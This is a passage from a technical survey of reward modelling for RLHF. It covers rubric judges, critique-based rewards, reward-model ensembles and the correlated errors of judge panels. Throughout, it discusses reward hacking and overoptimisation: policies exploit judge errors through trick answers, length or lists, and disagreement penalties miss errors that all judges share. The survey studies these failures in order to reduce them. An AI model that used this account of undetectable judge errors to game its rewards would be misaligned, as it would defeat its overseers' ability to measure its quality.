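|---|---|
| Rubric, one answer at a time | 42.1 |
| No rubric | 64.9 |
| Rubric, both answers together | 71.3 |

Ties probably explain most of the low score in the first row. On one set of pairs, that judge was right only 26.4% of the time, while guessing would give 50%, so the scoring must have counted many ties as errors. The rubrics seem sound, since the judge did well with them when it could compare the answers directly.

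A poor choice of criteria is a separate problem, as an example from Jiang and colleagues shows. A user asked for the difference between birding and bird watching. One answer correctly said that birding is the more active and committed pursuit. The other said that people do birding with their eyes and bird watching with their ears. RIFL generated eight criteria, and its judge marked the second answer as inaccurate but credited it for being organised, concise and neutral. Overall, the wrong answer met four criteria, while the right one met only two. Rubric-ARROW generated three criteria, all about the distinction itself, and chose the right answer.

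Rubric-ARROW scored 100 samples in 28 seconds, compared with 105 seconds for Rubric-RM and between 171 and 382 seconds for the reasoning judges RRM and RM-R1. Jiang and colleagues copied the other models' times from another paper, so the comparison is only rough. A scalar model would be faster than any of these.

### Training policies with Rubric-ARROW

The best evidence for the method comes from training a policy with it. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on several reward models and reported the average of two benchmarks, IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, and AlpacaEval, where a judge compares the model's answers with those of another model.

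| Reward model | IFEval | AlpacaEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 77.3 | 34.9 | 56.1 |
| RIFL | 78.6 | 45.1 | 61.9 |
| Skywork scalar model | 77.9 | 48.1 | 63.0 |
| RM-R1 | 78.4 | 48.0 | 63.2 |
| Rubric-ARROW before reinforcement learning | 79.0 | 48.2 | 63.6 |
| Rubric-ARROW | 80.7 | 50.1 | 65.4 |

The Skywork model, the stronger of the two scalar models compared earlier with generative ones, improved the policy by 6.9 points, while Rubric-ARROW improved it by 9.3. The scalar model hardly improved how well the policy followed exact instructions, where a rubric should help most. The AlpacaEval column averages a raw score and a length-corrected score. RM-R1's policy had the best raw score, 53.2% against 50.9% for Rubric-ARROW's. After the length correction, Rubric-ARROW's policy led RM-R1's by 49.3% to 42.7%, so longer answers may account for part of RM-R1's raw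 score.

The results were similar when Jiang and colleagues used the judge to choose pairs for DPO. The policy trained this way averaged 80.7% on IFEval, compared with 79.5% for Rubric-RM. In a best-of-n test on 100 prompts, the answers selected by Rubric-RM and Skywork got worse beyond eight candidates, while Rubric-ARROW's stayed close to the best available.

### Letting code check what it can

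A language model can misjudge even a criterion that has an exact answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes using ordinary code to check such criteria when scoring models that answer questions about images. If a criterion says that the answer must give the time on a clock, a language model only finds the time stated in the answer, and a program compares it with the correct time. For a criterion without an exact answer, the language model compares the answer with a written reference and gives no credit, half credit or full credit.

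The language model never sees the image, and when it extracts a value it doesn't see the correct one either. Otherwise it could fill in the right time even if the answer had left it out. Yu and colleagues tested this with 1,000 deliberately bad answers, some of which never reached a conclusion and some of which tried to trick the judge. The table shows how often the system wrongly gave credit:

| Version | Accuracy on ordinary answers (%) | Wrong credit, no conclusion (%) | Wrong credit, trick answers (%) |
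|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 95.0 | 11.5 | 18.0 |
| Language model sees the correct values | 94.6 | 15.7 | 22.4 |
| No checking by code | 95.3 | 15.1 | 21.2 |

Code did not change accuracy on ordinary answers, so a standard benchmark would have shown no benefit. It did reduce the errors a policy could learn to exploit, though nearly a fifth of the trick answers still got credit.

Yu and colleagues trained the judge, a language model, on combined judgements from several stronger models. Each stronger model applied the rubric to a sample answer, and the median credit for each criterion became the label. For example, credits of 0, 1 and 1 have a median of 1, so the one unusual judgement has no effect. This averaging happens once, before training, and the finished judge needs only one run per answer. Training raised its agreement with the labels from 71.7% of criteria to 95.0%. The labels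 are models' opinions, so this figure doesn't measure accuracy by human standards, and the judge will copy any mistake that most of the stronger models make.

They also changed how the criteria combine. A plain weighted sum lets good style make up for a wrong answer, as in the birding example. Instead, an answer gets zero reward if it fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. This also creates ties, because answers that fail for different reasons all get zero. Among the answers that pass, the system stretches the gaps between close scores. For example, a transcription with one mistake and another with ten might both score above 0.9 for similarity to the correct text, and stretching makes the difference large enough to learn from.

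Training with these rewards raised the average score of a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on 15 image benchmarks from 73.5% to between 77.7% and 78.2%, depending on the training data. Rewards that checked only the final answer raised it to between 76.4% and 77.4%. For both methods, Yu and colleagues chose the saved version of the model that scored best on these same benchmarks, so both methods' scores are probably a little high.

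### Using human critiques to check a judge's reasons

Rubric-ARROW's judge is rewarded for ranking two answers correctly, and DeepSeek-GRM's for picking the best answer. Neither reward depends on whether the written reasons are sound, and with only two answers to choose from, a judge can often be right for a bad reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by comparing judges' critiques with critiques written by people. Critiques were flawed in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and 44% of those made by a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1. In one example, a judge correctly preferred one of two essays on the causes of the French Revolution, but praised its structure and called both essays factually correct. The human critic had preferred it because the other essay contained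 historical errors.

The figures may understate the quality of some of these critiques, because a judge can give a valid reason that the human critic didn't mention. Still, rewarding only the choice reinforces good and bad reasons equally.

Their method, RM-NLHF, therefore adds a reward for the critique. GPT-5 mini extracts the main arguments from the human's critique and the judge's, then computes their F1 score, which is high only if the judge makes most of the human's points and few others. The judge earns 0 for a wrong choice and 1 for a right one, plus a bonus if a right choice comes with an F1 score above 0.5. On 49 critiques that Wang and colleagues labelled by hand, this test was right 86% of the time. Asking GPT-5 mini directly whether a critique was correct gave the right answer 49% of the time.

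Few preference datasets include human critiques, so Wang and colleagues trained a scalar model to predict the bonus for examples without them. They kept updating this model during training because its accuracy declined as the judge's critiques changed.

The critique reward improves accuracy by less than the paper reports. The paper gives the 7-billion-parameter judge an average of 64.8% over seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6% without the critique reward. But the seven scores it lists for the full method average 63.4%, so the gain is 1.9 points, not 3.2. The effect on policies looks larger. Four judge models compared a policy trained with RM-NLHF to one trained with a judge that had learned only from final choices. On average, they preferred the RM-NLHF policy 52% of the time and the other 39%, with the rest ties.

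Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ENGRICH*, argue that a single similarity score wastes much of what a human critique contains. Their method turns the critique into a rubric, which in this case grades the judge's critique and not the policy's answer. A rubric writer learns from 12,000 human critiques to list the key points that a good critique of two given answers should make. A second model, the verifier, marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique. With $m$ matched, $u$ missing and $e$ incorrect points, the critique scores

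$$q = \frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}$$

An incorrect point is weighted twice as heavily as a missing one. With three points matched, one missing and one incorrect, the score is 6/9, or 0.67. As in RM-NLHF, the score adds to the reward only when the judge chooses correctly.

The marks also help when every sampled judgement picks the wrong answer, which would otherwise leave GRPO with nothing to learn from. The judge is then given the key points that one of its critiques missed or got wrong, and judges again. The prompt doesn't reveal that the choice was wrong, so the judge can't simply switch to the other answer. If the new judgement picks the right answer, it replaces the old one in the group.

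Li and colleagues trained every method below on the same 60,000 pairs, of which 48,000 had no human critique. The table shows average accuracy over seven benchmarks:

| Training method | Qwen3-4B (%) | Gemma3-12B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the final choice only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

In this comparison, RM-NLHF made almost no difference to accuracy. A rival team ran it on different models and with less data than Wang and colleagues used, so its settings may not have been ideal. EnGRICH raised both models' accuracy by about three points. For Gemma, removing the reward for critiques lowered average accuracy to 68.2% and raised the share of correct choices that came with unreliable critiques from 17% to 26%.

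Continuing to train the rubric writer alongside the judge mattered even more. When the writer was frozen after its initial training on human critiques, the average fell to 66.7%, lower than when only the final choice was rewarded. After training, the judge runs without the rubric writer or the verifier, so scoring takes about as long as with an ordinary judge.

Li and colleagues also used the Gemma judges to train a newer 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy for 100 steps. The policy's IFEval score rose from 84.8% to 87.1% with the EnGRICH judge. It fell to 83.7% with the judge trained only on final choices and to 84.1% with the RM-NLHF judge.

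## Combining separately trained reward models

Most of the averaging described so far combines repeated judgements from a single trained reward model, which leaves that model's own mistakes in place. Separately trained reward models may make different mistakes, so combining their scores can cancel some of those mistakes.

### What makes the members differ

The easiest way to produce several reward models is to repeat the fine-tuning with different random seeds. The seed determines the value head's starting weights and the order of the training comparisons. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) built their ensembles this way in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained every member on all the data because models trained on less performed worse. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) instead uses three members, each trained on a random resample of the data in which some comparisons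 appear several times and others not at all.

Reward models that start from the same pretrained model begin with the same internal representations. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) therefore repeated the pretraining too, with seeds that changed both the starting weights and the sample of text. A developer can also use different base models, such as a Llama and a Qwen. The resulting reward models will usually score on different scales, so the developer has to standardise the scores before combining them.

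### Rules for combining the scores

If $r_1,\dots,r_k$ are the members' scores for an answer, the main ways to combine them are

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i, \qquad R_{\min} = \min_i r_i, \qquad R_{\text{pen}} = R_{\text{mean}} - c\cdot\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(r_i - R_{\text{mean}}\big)^2$$

The last rule subtracts the variance of the scores, multiplied by a constant $c$, so an answer loses reward when the members' scores for it differ. Some papers subtract a multiple of the standard deviation instead.

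Suppose three reward models score the two notes to the neighbour, where A is short and direct and B is warm but never mentions 10 pm:

| | A | B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 1.0 | 2.4 | B |
| Member 2 | 1.2 | 1.9 | B |
| Member 3 | 1.1 | 0.2 | A |
| Mean | 1.10 | 1.50 | B |
| Minimum | 1.00 | 0.20 | A |
| Mean minus 0.1 × variance | 1.10 | 1.41 | B |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 1.10 | 1.06 | A |

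The penalised mean switches from B to A when $c$ reaches about 0.45. The minimum works well here because two members overrated B's warmth. If member 3 had been wrong instead, the minimum would have rejected the better note.

The minimum also has a technical problem, because a reward model's arbitrary zero point can differ from prompt to prompt. If member 3 scored both notes two points lower, it would still prefer the same note, but its scores would be the minimum for both, and the other members would have no influence. The variance would also change, but the gap between the two notes' mean scores would not. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair, which pulls every model's scores for a prompt towards a common centre.

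### Testing ensembles against a gold reward model

Coste and colleagues adapted the gold-model test of Gao and colleagues. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 1.4 billion, and the proxy reward models had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. The gold model labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. In half of the experimental settings, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate the rate at which human labellers disagree. The five reward models in each ensemble differed only in their fine-tuning seed.

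In best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 answers, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models reached a gold score about 30% higher than the single-model average. The gain was about 75% when some labels were flipped. There was no overoptimisation when answers were selected by the minimum or the penalised mean of the ensemble's scores, but selecting by the plain mean did lead to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy.

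Overoptimisation was harder to control with PPO. Without a KL penalty, taking the minimum or the penalised mean of the reward models' scores reduced overoptimisation but didn't prevent it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which constrained the policy enough to lower its gold score.

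Disagreement among the members during training helps explain this. With noisy labels, the variance of the members' scores for the policy's answers rose about 2.5-fold when the reward was the mean, but only about 20% when it was the penalised mean with $c = 0.1$. Under the mean, the policy had evidently moved towards answers that some members scored too highly. Ensembles of four usually performed as well as ensembles of five, and noticeably better than ensembles of three.

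Random label flips are easy for an ensemble to handle, though. Human labellers can make the same mistake repeatedly, such as preferring longer answers, and every member trained on their choices can learn that bias.

### How much different pretraining helps

Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models for summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing factual news summaries. The first two tasks used human preferences. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times per task, producing 25 reward models for every task and size.

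The 25 largest reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more when choosing the best of 16 new summaries. Two models with the same pretraining picked the same summary 57% of the time, while two with different pretraining did so 40% of the time.

These differences inflate a model's own estimate of how much it has improved the output. When one of the large models picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its picks 2.21 points higher on average than a single random summary. The gain was 1.96 points under other models with the same pretraining and 1.68 under models with different pretraining. About a quarter of the apparent gain therefore disappeared under models with different pretraining, and a fine-tuning ensemble would have detected less than half of that loss.

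The next table shows how often the best of 64 summaries beat the starting policy's summary, according to a still larger T5 reward model. A single 3-billion-parameter reward model achieved 85.3%.

| Combining rule | Five fine-tuning seeds (%) | Five pretraining seeds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2 | 89.5 |
| Median | 86.7 | 88.9 |
| Minimum | 86.8 | 88.3 |

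Different pretraining helped under every combination rule, and the plain mean worked best for both kinds of ensemble. The evaluator was trained on the same comparisons as the models it evaluated, so it may share some of their errors. In ratings from a separately trained PaLM 2 model, different pretraining again had an advantage on Reddit summaries, but the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly on the assistant task. Single models scored significantly worse on both tasks.

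Ensembles also slowed overoptimisation in reinforcement learning but did not stop it. Eisenstein and colleagues lowered the KL coefficient from 0.1 to 0.01 on Reddit summaries, which let the policy move further from the reference policy. With the smallest reward models, the evaluator's score fell from −0.40 to −1.78 for a single reward model, from −0.39 to −1.31 for the mean of a fine-tuning ensemble, and from −0.37 to −0.82 for the mean of a pretraining ensemble. With the largest reward models and a coefficient of 0.01, the two ensembles scored almost the same (2.36 and 2.37), compared with 1.73 for the single model.

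Some failures appeared in every member. In the preference data for the assistant task, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. Lists made up about half of the answers from the policy trained on the ensemble, and from policies trained on three of its five members individually. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which made them less likely to contain a factual error but also less useful.

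Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members disagree about borderline answers but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction once the policy moves far from the training data. A penalty on disagreement can't help in that case, because the members agree. Coste and colleagues, whose labels came from a gold model instead of people, reached a more hopeful conclusion.

### Several heads or adapters on one model

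Storing and running five large reward models is expensive, and pretraining five costs far more. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, compared separate models with two cheaper designs. Let $M$ be the number of parameters in the main network, $L$ the number in a value head and $A$ the number in one set of LoRA's added matrices, called an adapter. An ensemble of $k$ members then has

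$$\underbrace{k(M+L)}_{\text{separate models}}, \qquad \underbrace{M+kL}_{\text{several heads}}, \qquad \underbrace{M+kL+kA}_{\text{several adapters}}$$

parameters. With three members and a 7-billion-parameter network, separate models need 21 billion parameters, while several heads need 7 billion plus a few thousand for each head. Several heads also need only one run of the network per answer. They lose the most diversity, however, because every head works from the same internal representation. If that representation doesn't distinguish a correct answer from a confident wrong one, no head can.

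Adapters let each member change the representation slightly, which restores some diversity. Each member then needs its own run, so adapters save memory but little computation. They didn't work well on a network that had never learned to predict rewards, so Zhang, Chen and colleagues first trained the whole network on part of the preference data.

In best-of-n selection, three adapters did as well as three separate models. After PPO, adapters averaged 4.35 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation scored out of 10, compared with 4.20 for several heads. Each score had an uncertainty of about 0.1, so this is weak evidence for adapters. The mean and a penalised mean performed about equally well. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, found that several heads matched a full ensemble. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning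 from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) also uses adapters, but with a training objective that increases the differences between them.

### Averaging weights instead of scores

WARM combines the models themselves. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, fine-tuned several reward models from one pretrained model and averaged their weights $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_k$ into a single set $\bar\phi$. The result costs no more to run than an ordinary reward model. If the weights are close together, a small change in them changes the score almost linearly, so

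$$r_{\bar\phi}(x,y) \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_{\phi_i}(x,y)$$

and averaging the weights does nearly the same thing as averaging the scores. In tests on 92,000 pairs of summaries, Ramé and colleagues found that the two methods were about equally accurate.

Averaging weights works only if the models share their pretraining. Separately pretrained networks can store the same feature in different units, so averaging them unit by unit would mix different features together. WARM therefore can't use the pretraining diversity that helped in the tests by Eisenstein and colleagues. Its members differ in data order, learning rate, dropout rate and, in one version, the stage of supervised fine-tuning they start from. WARM also produces only one score, so a developer can't take the minimum of several scores or penalise disagreement between them.

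Ramé and colleagues argue that averaging weights works better than averaging scores when some labels are wrong. Each model memorises the mislabelled examples differently, so averaging the weights reduces this memorisation, whereas averaging the scores preserves it. A policy trained with WARM beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time, as judged by the same large PaLM model that had labelled the training comparisons. The win rate therefore measures agreement with that model, not with people. Averaging more models delayed the point at which the policy's true quality collapsed.

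They also tried averaging several checkpoints from a single training run, which took less compute but was less accurate. Xue's comparison of WARM with PIRA used this weaker version, so it may understate how well WARM can perform.

### Training several experts and merging them

UMM-RM, which first appeared in December 2025, creates its members inside one network. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, start from a fine-tuned language model and make eight copies of its feed-forward layers, the parts that process each token separately. One copy, the shared expert, handles every token. A small router selects two, four or six of the other seven for each token, depending on the version. After training on preferences, Fu and Xue merge the experts' weights $\Theta_0,\dots,\Theta_7$ into one ordinary layer:

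$$\Theta_{\text{merged}} = 0.75\,\Theta_0 + \sum_{e=1}^{7} g_e\,\Theta_e, \qquad \sum_{e=1}^{7} g_e = 0.25$$

They choose the weights $g_e$ by testing the merged model on 1,000 preference pairs. For a model with 1.1 billion parameters, they measured these costs:

| Reward model | Training time (hours) | Time to score 32 answers (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scalar model | 1.0 | 382 |
| Experts without merging | 1.5 | 914 |
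| Ensemble of four models | 4.0 | 1,544 |
| UMM-RM | 2.0 | 382 |

The experts start as identical copies and learn in the same run from the same data, so they are likely to differ less than separately trained models do. The shared expert also supplies three quarters of the merged weights. As with WARM, the merged model gives no measure of disagreement.

In PPO, UMM-RM reached higher gold scores than a single model, WARM or four-model ensembles, at least with four or six routed experts, though the gold score still declined after its peak. The policies' answers differed less in head-to-head comparisons. With six routed experts, UMM-RM's policy won 22.0% of comparisons with the policy trained on the four-model mean, lost 17.6% and tied the rest. With four, it won 11.8% and lost 17.1%. The base models were also weak. The ordinary 1.1-billion-parameter reward model picked the preferred answer in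 only 44.6% of Anthropic's helpfulness pairs, worse than guessing. UMM-RM reached 57.6% and the mean of the ensemble 55.0%.

### Ten heads on a frozen Gemma model

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) used several heads to measure how much a reward depends on chance in training. They trained a reward model based on Gemma-2B with one head, added nine more, froze the main network and trained only the heads. The original training took 51 hours, and training the heads took another seven.

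The ten heads then scored the preferred answers in four sections of RewardBench. In every section, the median variance across heads was at least 3.8, a standard deviation of about two points. That is large, since a two-point gap between two answers implies an 88% chance that the higher-scoring one is preferred. Different zero points can't explain all of the variance, because the gap between the preferred and rejected answers also varied substantially across heads.

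Freezing the network hides any variation that retraining it would cause, but some of the measured variation may be left over from the heads' random starting weights. The heads trained for only 2,060 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, which could move a weight by at most about 0.02, roughly the size of a typical starting weight. Part of the heads' disagreement could therefore come from stopping early rather than from uncertainty about what people prefer.

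To use the variance in training, Banerjee and colleagues multiplied the KL penalty by it:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \lambda\,\sigma^2(x,y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $r$ is the mean of the heads and $\sigma^2$ is their variance. The penalty for raising the probability of an answer is larger when the heads disagree about it. Of 80 small GPT-2 policies trained with this penalty, 5% scored worse than the starting policy under a larger reward model, compared with 29% of 80 policies trained with an ordinary penalty. The average rewards of the two groups were statistically indistinguishable, at 0.34 and 0.31 respectively.

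The ordinary runs appear to have used a KL coefficient of one, whereas variances of 3 or more make the new penalty several times stronger on average, so raising the ordinary coefficient might have produced some of the same safety. However, an earlier simulation in *Towards Reliable Alignment* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) suggests that the weighting itself matters. The weighting cut the standard deviation of the policies' returns from 0.13 to 0.04 when the variances of different answers ranged from 3 to 100, but only from 0.14 to 0.12 when they ranged from 70 to 100.

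### One formula behind the combining rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty are versions of one formula. They imagine an adversary who can shift weight towards the members with the lowest scores, but who pays a price for moving away from equal weights. If that price is the KL coefficient $\lambda$, the lowest value the adversary can reach, including the payment, is

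$$\tilde r = -\lambda \log\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{-r_i/\lambda}\right)$$

When $\lambda$ is very large, the adversary can't afford to change anything and $\tilde r$ is the mean. When $\lambda$ is close to zero, all the weight goes to the lowest score and $\tilde r$ is the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, $\tilde r$ is exactly the mean minus $\sigma^2/2\lambda$, which is the variance penalty with $c = 1/(2\lambda)$. The three scores for each note to the neighbour give:

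| $\lambda$ | A, full formula | B, full formula | B, variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.10 | 1.45 | 1.46 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| 0.1 | 1.07 | 0.31 | −2.93 |

The variance penalty is a good approximation until $\lambda$ becomes small. It then gives B a reward of −2.93, although no member scored B below 0.2.

Small values of $\lambda$ are common in practice. Coste and colleagues got good results with a KL coefficient of 0.01 and values of $c$ between 0.1 and 0.5, whereas the formula recommends $c = 50$ for that coefficient. Hahami and colleagues allow the adversary's penalty coefficient to differ from the KL coefficient, but the two would have to differ enormously for the formula to give the values of $c$ that Coste and colleagues used. Hahami and colleagues derive the rule without testing it on a policy. They also point out that five members give a poor estimate of the variance,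 with a typical error of about 71%, so a large $c$ would multiply a very noisy estimate.

### The cost of penalising unfamiliar answers

Reward models tend to disagree more about answers unlike those in their training data. Some of these answers are good, and a penalty on disagreement discourages the policy from giving them. Coste and colleagues acknowledge that using the lowest of the models' scores can be too cautious for this reason, and Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that a policy trained without a penalty may get a higher reward when the reward estimates are accurate.

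The variance-weighted KL penalty makes the cost easy to calculate. Setting the derivative of its objective to zero gives the best policy as

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\mu(x)}{\lambda\,\sigma^2(x,y)} - 1\right)$$

where $\mu(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. (Banerjee and colleagues give a version without $\mu(x)$, which would make the policy depend on the reward's arbitrary zero point.) If the heads disagree very strongly about one answer and much less about the others, the fraction for that answer is close to zero. Its probability then falls to about $e^{-1}$, or 37%, of its starting value, even if its average score is high.

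Whether uncertainty should count against an answer depends on the goal. Hahami and colleagues derive a second formula, with the signs reversed, from a Bayesian argument that doesn't guard against the worst case. For normally distributed scores, it adds $\sigma^2/2\lambda$ to the mean, so the policy favours uncertain answers. That could help it discover good ones, but it would also reward the errors that a policy is likely to exploit.

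Penalising disagreement may still discourage fewer good answers than the usual alternative, a KL penalty. An ordinary KL penalty applies to every departure from the starting policy, including those that every member of the ensemble scores as improvements. In experiments by Coste and colleagues, penalising disagreement allowed a KL coefficient 20 times smaller than a single reward model needed.

A better estimate of uncertainty would also reduce the reward that good answers lose. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) argues that the penalty should be small for typical answers and large for atypical ones, and that the estimate must account for reward so that good answers lose little. Ensemble disagreement meets that condition only partly, because it can be high for a good unusual answer and low for a bad one that every member overrates. Developers can also seek a second judgment when the models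 disagree. Hahami and colleagues cite a system that sends uncertain cases to a stronger judge, which may reward a good but unfamiliar answer.

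## Why averaging cannot remove errors that judges share

Averaging scores from several judges, which can be any models that score answers, does not remove the mistakes they all make. The more correlated the judges' errors are, the less averaging helps. Developers who seek a second opinion only when their reward models disagree will also miss these shared mistakes.

### What correlation costs

Suppose $J$ judges score the same answer, and let $e_j$ be the difference between judge $j$'s score and the answer's true quality. Across answers, each judge's error averages zero and has variance $s^2$, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\rho$. To find the variance of the mean error $\bar e$, add up the $J$ variances and the $J(J-1)$ covariances, which average $\rho s^2$, and divide by $J^2$:

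$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{J s^2 + J(J-1)\rho s^2}{J^2} = s^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{(J-1)\rho}{J}\right)$$

With uncorrelated errors this is the familiar $s^2/J$. Otherwise the variance approaches $\rho s^2$ as $J$ grows, and adding judges can't push it any lower. The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges whose mean would have the same variance:

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

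| Correlation of errors | 3 judges | 9 judges | 21 judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 21 | Unlimited |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 10 |
| 0.36 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Even a correlation of $\rho = 0.1$ between judges' errors limits the panel to ten effective judges. The correlation between their scores is not a substitute for $\rho$, because two excellent judges will give highly correlated scores when both follow the quality of the answers. Measuring $\rho$ therefore requires something to compare the scores with, such as human labels.

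### Measurements on two panels

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-32B. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority label from 100 human annotators counted as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to $9/(1+8\times 0.391) = 2.18$ independent ones. Five judges were equivalent to 1.96, and at this correlation no panel, however large, could be equivalent to more than about 2.6.

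All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% in a simulation of independent judges. Shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of this gap when Kohli sorted the pairs into three levels of difficulty. A shared tendency to answer "contradiction" explains some of the rest. That label made up 51% of the wrong verdicts on the pairs that every judge got wrong, but it was the right label for only 16.5% of all pairs.

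Some of these errors may be defensible readings, because Kohli drew a third of the pairs from those that human annotators disagreed on most, where the majority label may have won narrowly. But the judges were also less reliable than their agreement suggested. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never agree on a wrong answer.

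Changing the voting rule didn't help much. Kohli tried weighting votes by accuracy and estimating each judge's typical errors, but neither method closed more than 11% of the gap, even with access to the correct labels. The best single judge nearly matched the panel on these pairs (71.8%) and beat it on two other datasets (84.2% to 77.7% and 91.2% to 88.7%). But a developer would need labels to find out which judge is best.

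*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) built a panel of 21 judges by giving three prompts to each of seven model families. The judges checked whether a product description supported a stated attribute, such as the colour silver. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the panel was worth about 2.6 independent judges. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between those from different families.

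The formula equates three prompts for one family to 1.5 independent judges, and one prompt for each of three families to 1.8. Accuracy is also higher with three families, at 91.8% compared with 89.9% for one. PIRA, which averages one model's scores under several instructions, resembles the single-family panel, though the correlation between its scalar scores could be quite different.

Unlike Kohli's panel, the full Amazon panel clearly beat its best member, by 95.2% to 92.1%, even though the two panels had similar effective sizes. Effective size describes how much averaging reduces variance, but whether a panel beats its best member also depends on how much weaker the other members are.

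The way Scarinci and colleagues built the reference labels also favored the Amazon panel. A language model had generated each product description to fit an intended label. The panel's majority matched that label in 88.9% of cases, and the researchers accepted those labels without human review. Any error that the panel shared with the generator therefore counted as a correct answer, so the true correlation may be higher than 0.36.

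### Why disagreement doesn't reveal shared errors

Several of the combining rules for ensembles lower an answer's reward when the members disagree about it. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what such a penalty can detect. In the simplest version of their model, each judge's error is the sum of a shared part $c$ and an individual part $u_j$, all independent of one another. If $D$ is the variance of the judges' scores for one answer, then

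$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

The shared part raises or lowers every score equally, so it drops out of the disagreement. Disagreement measures only the individual errors, which are the ones that averaging reduces anyway. Compare two panels of four judges whose errors have the same total variance:

| Panel | Shared variance | Individual variance | Variance of the mean error | Expected disagreement |
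|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly shared errors | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.925 | 0.075 |
| Mostly individual errors | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.675 |

Judges on the panel with mostly individual errors disagree nine times as much, but their mean score is far more accurate. A developer who chose the panel with less disagreement would choose the worse one. Disagreement can still help find ambiguous prompts or answers that one judge has misread.

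No other calculation on the judges' scores can reveal a shared error either. Suppose three judges score the warm but vague note to the neighbour at 2.0, 1.8 and 1.9. The note may deserve 1.9, in which case the judges are all nearly right, or it may deserve 0.9, in which case they all overrate warmth by about a point. The scores are the same in both cases, and so are their mean, minimum and variance.

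Afrin and Shihab prove in general that judges' scores alone cannot separate true quality from shared error. Adding any function of the answer that averages zero to the true quality, and subtracting it from every judge's error, changes the shared error but leaves every score the same. More judges or a cleverer calculation on the same scores therefore can't separate the two. Separating them requires evidence from outside the panel or an assumption about what shared errors look like.

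### How much the best of many answers is overrated

Shared errors do the most damage when someone selects answers for their high scores. Suppose someone chooses the answer with the highest mean score across judges from $K$ answers to a prompt. Afrin and Shihab bound how far the chosen answer's mean score exceeds its true quality. They exclude any error that is the same for every answer to the prompt, since it can't affect the choice.

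Let $v$ be the variance of the mean error, and assume that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with that variance. Then for any positive number $\lambda$,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{k\le K} \bar e_k\Big] \;\le\; \frac{\log K}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda v}{2}$$

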